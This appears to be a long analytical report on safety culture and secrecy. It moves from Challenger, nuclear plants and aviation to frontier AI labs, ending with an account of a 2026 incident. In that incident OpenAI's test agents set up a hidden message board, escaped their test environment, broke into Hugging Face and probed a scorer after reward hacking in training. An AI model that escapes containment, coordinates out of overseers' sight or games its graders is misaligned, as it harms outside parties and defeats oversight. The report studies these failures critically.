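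She suspected that the better teams were more willing to talk about errors. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results observed the units and interviewed staff to check this. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. The study covered only eight units and couldn't measure how many errors went undetected, so it doesn't prove that the open teams were safer.

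Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 25%. The first records 16 errors and the second records 10, although the second makes twice as many.

Studies of safety climate that rely on workers' injury reports could be biased in either direction. If a good climate encourages workers to report injuries that others would hide, the studies will underestimate its benefit. If unhappy workers both complain about the climate and remember more injuries, the studies will overestimate it. Deaths and crashes are harder to hide, but they are too rare for most comparisons.

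Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, because a lab that discloses more cases of misbehaviour than its rivals may just look harder and admit more. A fair comparison by outsiders would require the same tests on each lab's models or equal access to each lab's internal records.

### How Microsoft's organisation predicted faults in Windows

A study at Microsoft bears more directly on product defects than evidence about worker injuries does. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) examined more than 3,000 of the program files that make up Windows Vista to see whether facts about the people who had worked on a file could predict if it would be prone to failures after release.

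They used eight measures of organisation. These included how many engineers had edited the file, how many of those had since left the company, how many parts of the company had contributed, and how far up the hierarchy one had to go to find a single person in charge of most of the work. They then compared the predictions with those from conventional measures of the code:

| Basis for the prediction | Share of flagged files that were failure-prone | Share of failure-prone files that it flagged |
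|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86% | 84% |
| How much the code had changed | 79% | 80% |
| How complex the code was | 79% | 66% |
| How much of the code the tests had covered | 84% | 54% |
| Faults found before release | 74% | 63% |

Knowing who had worked on a file was more useful than knowing how many faults testers had already found in it. One explanation is that when many teams edit the same code, nobody understands all of it, and engineers who leave take knowledge with them.

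The study is limited as evidence for the strong claim. It measured the organisation's structure rather than its culture, so it doesn't show whether the engineers trusted each other or felt rushed. The most difficult parts of Windows may also have needed more engineers and had more faults however the work was organised, and Nagappan and colleagues didn't test whether reorganising it would reduce failures. Still, the study measured faults in the product itself, and that part of the strong claim has the least support from disasters and injury surveys.

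### Can a good culture make dangerous technology reliable?

Researchers disagree about how much even an excellent culture can achieve. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which they called high-reliability organisations. One habit of these organisations that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described is a preoccupation with failure, which means that staff treat a small irregularity as evidence about the whole system. In a story these researchers often repeat, a sailor on an aircraft carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine might suck it in. The officers diverted all the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor in a ceremony.

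The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their many parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and they are tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest.

Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected high-reliability theory to do well, since there had been no accidental nuclear war. But he found a long series of close calls, and safety measures had helped cause some of them. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if contact with the base was lost, the crew could report whether it had been attacked. In January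 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If the plane had hit the radar, or if a bomb had gone off, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He also found that military organisations had often failed to learn from close calls, because admitting them would have embarrassed those in charge. However, the record can support either side, since Perrow's followers can point to the close calls and defenders of high-reliability theory can reply that none of them ended in disaster.

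The two theories are partly compatible, because a good culture could make accidents much rarer without eliminating them. That would be enough for an airline, but perhaps not for a technology whose first major accident could be irreversible. High-reliability research is also biased, because researchers chose organisations that had succeeded. Many of these had generous funding, long training and no competitors, and their culture may have depended on those advantages.

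### Is "culture" just what people say after a disaster?

Once an aircraft has crashed, investigators can search years of emails for someone who expressed a doubt. Most large organisations have such emails, including the many that never have a disaster. If "bad culture" only means that people didn't act on warnings, it describes the accident again without explaining it. Vaughan makes a related point about Challenger, where danger signals that had looked weak or routine at the time seemed clear to outsiders afterwards.

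One answer is to judge the culture before the accident. Studies that measured safety climate first and injuries later did this, and found a modest effect. NASA is a less formal example. In 1997 Vaughan wrote that the reforms after Challenger had left many of its organisational causes untouched. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Vaughan worked with the investigators, whose report reached similar conclusions. She had identified the problem before the second disaster, but this is not a strict test, because she had not predicted a particular accident and thinks that mistakes like Challenger could happen in any organisation.

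Even if culture matters, managers may not be able to change it on demand. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. They see culture as shared habits and meanings that develop over time and depend on who has power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the pilot still has to act, and the decision will stand only if the airline has already decided to accept a small loss to avoid a catastrophe.

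The same applies to official critics. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told one member of a team to argue against the others. This had little effect when the disagreement wasn't sincere or the rest of the team saw it as a formality. They recommend giving real critics independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over decisions. Thiokol's engineers were able to object, but their objection had no effect once their managers had made up their minds.

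Some technology companies use an "error budget" to keep their online services running, which is a good example of what Kroll and colleagues want. Managers decide in advance how much downtime they will accept. If a service uses up its allowance, engineers may delay new features until it is stable again. Senior managers can overrule them, but only by going through a burdensome review. The arrangement works because the company commits to the limit before anyone knows which launch will be delayed.

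This argument is convincing about quick fixes such as a training course or a new slogan. It also makes culture harder to test, because if each practice works only as part of the whole, an experiment on a single practice may show no effect. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge some of the gaps, including that research on psychological safety and diversity has measured productivity and profit more often than safety.

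### How far does this apply to AI?

Some people want AI labs to operate more like nuclear plants or aircraft carriers. A carrier's crew learns what normal looks like by carrying out the same operations thousands of times, with equipment that changes slowly. A frontier lab releases a new model every few months, and each may behave in ways its predecessor didn't, so even staff who are preoccupied with failure may not know which oddities to worry about.

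Faults are also harder to explain in an AI model than in a shuttle or an aircraft. Cold made the O-rings stiff, so they sealed the joint too slowly. MCAS is closer to AI because it acted on its own, but it followed a rule that engineers could read and rewrite. Engineers can't read a neural network like that, and Anthropic was unable to trace one dangerous behaviour in its models to a single cause. Boeing's managers could have fixed the problem if they had listened to the question about the sensor, but a lab's managers who listened to a similar warning might only be able to postpone the release.

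Staff at AI labs are therefore likely to struggle often, as the Challenger engineers did, to quantify a hunch. OpenAI's testers were in much the same position with the flattering version of GPT-4o. This makes the burden of proof very important, because a lab that requires proof of danger before it delays a model will stop fewer releases the less it understands its models.

Deviance may also be easier to normalise at an AI lab. Models often do strange things that turn out to be harmless, so staff learn to ignore them. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training tasks as false alarms. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which a shuttle's seal could not do. A series of clean test results may therefore be even weaker evidence of safety than NASA's series of successful flights.

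Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too unusual for these lessons to apply. They point out that large online services are also complex, change constantly and fail in surprising ways, yet companies keep them running very reliably. But Dobbe repeats a principle from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A chatbot that is always available may still give a user dangerous advice. A model's tendency to deceive may also stay hidden until it causes harm, whereas engineers can see immediately when a website is down.

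The lessons apply best to decisions about faults that someone has already noticed, because these depend on people and incentives at AI labs much as they did at NASA and Boeing. They apply less well to finding hidden faults, which also requires scientific methods that don't yet exist. The Vista study gives some reason to think that how a lab is organised also affects how many faults a model has to begin with. But Windows consisted of thousands of files that Microsoft could trace to particular teams, while a frontier model is a single network in which everyone's work is mixed together.

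## Does secrecy make dangerous technology less safe?

Critics of secrecy start from the problem that the person who could recognise a fault in a frontier model may work in another team or another company. The people who build a system tend to share assumptions about it, and an outsider may notice faults that those assumptions hide. METR's *Updates* include two examples. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported similar results after three weeks at OpenAI. Nobody knows what the companies' own staff would have found with three more weeks. In both cases the lab had to give the testers access, but did not have to publish anything about its systems.

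Critics also argue that sharing news of a near miss at one organisation can prevent an accident at another. Suppose ten operators use the same design, and each will trigger the same hidden fault once, with a 10% chance of disaster each time. If the first operator warns the others and they all fix the fault, the total risk is 10%. If each learns only from its own experience, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. These numbers are invented, and the benefit would be smaller if some operators ignored the warning.

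### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the US Army confined knowledge of the atomic bomb to Los Alamos in New Mexico. The plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the kind needed for the bomb, but most of its workers didn't know what they were making. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman recalls that his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge because the plant kept getting its uranium measurements wrong.

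Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution and asked if they would handle the purified material in the same way. They saw no reason not to. The Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never hold so much, so it thought there was no danger. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. In water, a small fraction of that amount can start a chain reaction and release enough radiation to kill people nearby. An accident of this kind happened at Oak Ridge in 1958, when uranium solution collected in a drum and irradiated eight workers.

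Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept in one place and sent Feynman to inspect the plant at Oak Ridge. He found conditions worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes of uranium in two rooms on either side of the same wall. The plant needed to space the boxes out and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain them. The colonel agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and began redesigning the plant.

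This is a clear case of secrecy creating a danger and disclosure reducing it, but the account rests mostly on the memory of Feynman, who enjoyed telling stories. The National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, and Explore Oak Ridge, a local tourism site, dates the visit to 1944. The disclosure was also narrow, since Feynman explained neutrons to the engineers who needed to know about them and not to the public.

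In Feynman's other story about secrecy, he took over a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months. Feynman gives all the credit to the explanation, but he had also replaced a manager who was distracted by playing with the machines, and the group had begun running several problems at once. If he is even partly right, telling people more can help them build a dangerous technology faster as well as handle it more safely.

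Secrecy also failed to stop the most important leak. Feynman's friend Klaus Fuchs was passing details of the bomb from Los Alamos to a Soviet contact while the Army was reluctant to let Oak Ridge's engineers learn about slow neutrons.

### Two warnings that did not get through

In November 1975, operators were restarting a reactor near Leningrad after an unplanned shutdown when power surged in one part of the core and destroyed a fuel channel. The reactor was the same type as those at Chernobyl, and the accident revealed weaknesses in how that type behaved at low power. The IAEA panel's second report on Chernobyl found that poor communication between the organisations running Soviet plants had left Chernobyl's operators unaware of what had happened at Leningrad and why. On the night of the 1986 accident, they were running their reactor at low power with most of its control rods withdrawn.

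It's impossible to know whether the Chernobyl operators would have stopped if they had heard about Leningrad. A later warning did reach other plants, but it had little effect. In 1983, physicists starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the control rod fault that later contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor's designers told the other plants that they would limit how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. Soviet secrecy made such a problem easier to forget, because no newspaper or foreign regulator could ask about it, but the designers already had the information they needed to act.

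The American example involved hardly any deliberate secrecy. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the reactor had plenty of water because of a misleading gauge, so they turned off the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they avoided serious damage.

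Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, realised that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. In memos over the following months, two of them urged the company to tell its other customers not to turn off the pumps too early. Another department had a technical question about the advice, nobody answered it promptly, and the instructions did not go out. In March 1979 a valve stuck open on another of the company's reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, while it was running at nearly full power. The operators cut back the emergency water, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

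The warning didn't reach the other plants because no one was responsible for making sure it did. Babcock & Wilcox wasn't protecting a secret or worried about a rival. A lab that publishes a great deal could make the same mistake if its staff assume that someone else has passed on the important information.

### Sharing with competitors but not with the public

After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It collects reports of problems from every plant, works out which ones matter to other plants, and tells those plants what to do. It also sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but the heads of the companies learn each other's, and the industry's joint insurer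 takes them into account when setting premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the nuclear companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. Most had a local monopoly on electricity, so few competed directly and they lost little by helping one another. Frontier AI labs may also fear that one disaster would discredit their whole industry, but they compete for the same customers.

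Peer pressure from INPO was not always enough. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company's leaders left the following year after INPO blamed them in a damning letter. Rees argued that INPO's authority depended partly on the regulator's backing. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply in the 1980s, but the regulator also tightened its rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from sharing.

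A campaign group later sued to see the INPO reports that the regulator held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them, since INPO had supplied them voluntarily and would not normally release them to the public. Companies may admit more problems when the public can't read the reports, but residents near a badly rated plant then don't learn its rating.

Aviation developed a different mixture of openness and confidentiality. In December 1974 a TWA crew misread the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and crashed into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no reliable way to warn pilots at other airlines.

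The FAA responded by setting up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over running it. The FAA also agreed not to penalise many unintentional violations if the pilot reported them within ten days. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, then publish the accounts in a database that anyone can search. Because reporting is voluntary, the database can reveal a new danger but not how common it is.

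Since 2007, American airlines have also pooled data recorded on their flights. A non-profit, MITRE, holds the data, and each airline can compare itself with the average without seeing any one rival's figures. An airline's competitors can learn that a landing approach is dangerous without learning which of its pilots nearly crashed there. Both industries therefore decide separately who may see each kind of information.

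### What secrecy protects

Early nuclear research shows how secrecy can help. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German physicists, relying on a misleading measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians doubt that this choice alone caused the German bomb project to fail, but publishing the graphite measurement would have helped it. Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

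Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He treated openness about safety methods, goals, capabilities, scientific results and source code as separate choices. In the short term, he expected most openness to be beneficial, because more people could use and improve the technology. He also thought it might bring in outsiders particularly interested in safety. Near the arrival of very advanced AI, however, sharing code and research could shrink the leading developer's advantage and leave that developer less time for testing. He thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good in both periods.

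His argument assumes that the leading lab will use its lead to work on safety, but a secretive lab might use it to go faster. The argument also depends on the lab's security. A model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, fit in a file. Whoever copies them gets the finished model without paying for the training, and can usually train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The lab can't recall a copied file, even if it withdraws the model from its own website. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

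Releasing a model is most dangerous when it has a capability that helps attackers more than defenders. If a model can design a pathogen, releasing its weights gives that ability to everyone at once, while vaccines still take time to make. Keeping the weights and some test results secret therefore protects people who will never use the model. Labs can still share near misses, because they can describe how a model evaded its monitors without releasing the model.

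### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research.

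Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid accelerating other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers which of them depended on evidence they couldn't see.

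Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He added that the information was commercially sensitive.

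The first reason is serious, because if the evidence shows which research tasks AI now does well and how to organise people around it, a competitor could copy the arrangement within weeks. But readers can't tell how much of the deleted material fits that description and how much was merely valuable to a company about to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible obstacles to further progress, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This was a question on which METR most needed criticism, because it had seen no major obstacle in the next 12 months but had changed its mind several times and was not confident. Outside researchers might have spotted an obstacle that METR had missed, or confirmed that there was none, but they now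 have little to work with.

An earlier omission is harder to justify. METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August, and found that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version added that it was plausibly above two. Publishing that addition would not have helped a rival's research. It might have made a rival hurry, since in some race models the risk rises when a lab knows that a competitor is ahead. But Anthropic had already told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster.

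METR has sometimes had to leave out less. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models to study misaligned agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it notes in the text. These are only a few reports, but it makes sense that evidence about how models misbehave was easier to publish than evidence about why research was speeding up.

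### Who gets to look, and who chooses them

Inspection by a trusted outsider such as INPO is an obvious compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Anthropic takes this approach in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it will show evaluators more and let them report their conclusions.

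CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, though not to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risk, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with the least access still need the company's approval to publish. The November assessment had separate terms, so its redactions don't show how the new arrangement will work.

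Anthropic also decides which outside evaluators can test its models. In September 2026 it declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). INPO inspects every American nuclear plant, and a plant's owner can't replace it with a more lenient inspector. An AI evaluator that depends on a lab's invitation is more like New York's garages, even if, as METR says of itself, it takes no payment.

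Each evaluator is also another place someone could steal secrets from. In 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. They later probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained no sensitive information. It publicly described both incidents as near misses so that others could learn from them.

### What could labs share without helping rivals go faster?

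A useful test is whether a fact explains how a system failed or how to build a better one. Most facts do both, so the ratings below are judgements.

| What a lab might share | Value for safety | Help to a rival's progress |
|---|---|---|
| An account of an accident or near miss | High | Low |
| How its tests missed a fault | High | Low |
| A weakness in its monitoring | High | Low, but attackers could use it before a repair |
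| How to find training tasks that a model can cheat on | High | Moderate |
| How fast its research is speeding up | High for governments | Low, though it may make rivals hurry |
| What is causing the speed-up | Moderate | High |
| The model's weights | Moderate, since outsiders can study them | Very high |

The information in the first two rows is the easiest to share and the closest to what airlines and nuclear plants exchange. A lab could report that its agent broke out of a test, which safeguard failed and what would have stopped the agent, without revealing how it trained the agent. The main reasons to hold back are embarrassment and legal liability, and aviation reduced both by protecting people who report.

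It is harder to decide whether a lab should share repairs to its training tasks. When Anthropic repaired the tasks that taught its models to cheat, it made the models safer, but a model that can't cheat on a task also has to learn the skill the task is meant to teach. A rival that copied the repairs might therefore get a model that is both safer and more capable. Sharing them would still make sense if the rival would otherwise train on flawed tasks and release the result, but it would make less sense if the flaws were limiting what the rival's models could do.

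A lab that won't tell competitors what caused a speed-up could still tell governments. Thezvi supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full, roughly 100-page report. Officials could then judge whether the deleted evidence is as alarming as METR's conclusions imply, if they have staff who can understand it and keep it from leaking.

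## What part did culture and haste play in OpenAI's 2026 agent break-in?

Information can also fail to spread within a single lab. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Weeks earlier, some OpenAI staff had seen agents doing forbidden things.

OpenAI published its account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. It had reasons to word both carefully. According to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026), outside lawyers had helped with the company's response, and Alabama's attorney general had just sent it a subpoena. The account is most believable where it reflects badly on OpenAI, as it does when describing several missed warnings.

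### Who knew what, and when

The agents were supposed to work separately. In May, some of them began leaving notes for each other on a server that supplied them with software, which became an improvised message board. OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | One internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
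| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity knocked out the server. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. |
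| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask if the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that its own agents were responsible. |

The leaders in charge of the response in early July did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet responders had traced an alert to the message board eight days earlier. OpenAI has not explained where the information stopped being passed on, and in August it was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

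This gap affected what kind of problem the leaders thought they had. If the problem is only a compromised server, the response is to find the hole and close it. OpenAI's staff did this competently, revoking the agents' credentials, blocking the known routes and reporting the flaw to the server's maker. But someone who also knew that agents had been cooperating and getting online since May would have had reason to worry about the agents themselves, and rebuilding the server did not change them. The agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

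OpenAI also had a tool that might have raised the alarm, but it did not use it on these tests. Its models reason in writing before they act, and other AI systems, called chain-of-thought monitors, read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI was already running these monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of the work its coding agents did for staff.

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some of its other safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking would defeat the purpose of a test that measures hacking. But a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without interfering, so this reason does not explain why the monitors were missing. OpenAI explains only that its monitoring had focused more on internal coding work than on research. As a result, the company did not learn what its agents had done until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish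 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI puts much of the blame for the agents' search for a way out on reward hacking, which its training had accidentally encouraged. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the set-up, copied the original and received the reward. In another, an agent was told to change the time on a post, but the website gave it no way to do so. The agent took control of the computer it was working on and changed the time anyway, and again the reward reinforced what it had done. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

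Some training tasks were impossible by mistake. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files it could not open because it had no internet access. After trying for a long time, it attacked the software server. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks, but the size of its training runs makes it hard to catch them all. Anthropic had a similar problem that spring.

The hacking test made matters worse. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' models can, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join in.

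Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, found the same pattern. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers. They attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would check whether they had found those answers honestly. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

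A lab with plenty of time and a good culture might have set the same test. To find the limit of a model's ability, testers need tasks that no model has solved yet, and even this test's designers could not always tell which tasks were impossible. Such a lab might also have trained its models to work in teams, which OpenAI believes is how its own models learned to seek each other out. But it would have had a better chance of noticing the danger of combining these tasks with this training before the combination caused harm.

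The outside investigation provides independent evidence of what the agents did in July, but there is almost no independent evidence of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their investigation did not cover the training incidents in May, how the company had investigated the July incident, or what it planned to change. They say that some of their wording was influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations into the root causes of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

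### Warnings about monitoring

The most direct evidence of haste appeared in The New York Times on 29 September. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to be done as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

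The reporters saw messages between the employees and the executives, so this is better evidence than most testimony about working conditions. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from two anonymous sources, but they had identified the same gap that OpenAI admitted to in August. They don't seem to have predicted an attack on another company, though their warning could still have been useful.

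It is less clear how a release date could have caused this failure. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody needed to rush its tests to meet a launch date. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, played a smaller part. Deadlines for other models could plausibly have done harm indirectly if they kept staff from building better monitoring for the environment that all the models shared, but this is an inference.

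OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety problems. He said it had slowed some of its AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". The Times printed no denial of the email exchange.

Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI also had mixed experiences. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems that could have let it read staff messages. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a non-profit, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. Its report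 made no progress until one of its analysts contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company, who were responsive. Neither flaw was connected to the break-in, and OpenAI fixed the September one. But the two cases suggest that warnings got further at OpenAI when the person reporting them knew whom to contact there.

### What a departing safety lead meant by "broken"

In October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express, he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

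David Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. He calls this trial and error and writes that it "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He told NPR that the method had worked well for chatbots (transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He thinks it no longer works because agents act in the world, so each failure can do more harm.

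Robinson would prefer an approach closer to that of an airport or a nuclear plant, where another person or system catches a tired mechanic's mistake before it causes an accident. By contrast, after the alert of 27 June, on-call staff judged that the test could go on, and no second check overruled them.

The break-in fits his argument less well in another respect, because it happened inside the lab before any release, so OpenAI was not waiting for customers to find the prototype's faults. But its staff did something similar in early July when they repaired the fault they knew about, restarted the tests and learned from what went wrong next. Some trial and error is probably unavoidable with systems that nobody fully understands, but it is much harder to defend when the errors can affect another company's servers.

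Robinson resigned over these problems, so he is hardly a neutral witness, and his job showed him more of launches than of research tests. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed and argued for a change of thinking, but that the pace inside the company made this nearly impossible. If he is right, haste shortened the tests and also left people no time to discuss whether they were adequate. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

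### Were people afraid to speak?

A different group of former employees remembers OpenAI's culture more fondly. In an open letter that October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested against their dismissal from the company's safety and alignment staff. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and they wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. They said that until then staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that this was part of what made the company special. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had both worked on the investigation into the break-in.

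They have an interest in praising the old norms, because they are complaining that OpenAI changed them. But people who have just lost their jobs do not often praise their employer, and their description is compatible with the Times report. The two employees who worried about monitoring wrote to top executives, and the responders on 27 June identified the message board. People seem to have had enough psychological safety to speak, but what they said had too little effect on decisions, much as happened with Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch.

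Korbak and colleagues believe their dismissal has since made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI was developing a problem it did not have in July, just as it was writing new rules that depend on staff reporting what they see.

### How strong is the link to rivals?

In its blog post, OpenAI attributes the incident to flaws in training, testing, monitoring and escalation (passing a problem up to someone with the authority to act on it). The post does not mention competition. The argument that rivalry was to blame has to rely on the release dates in the emails, and a company can have many other reasons to want a product out on time, including investors, customers and its own earlier promises.

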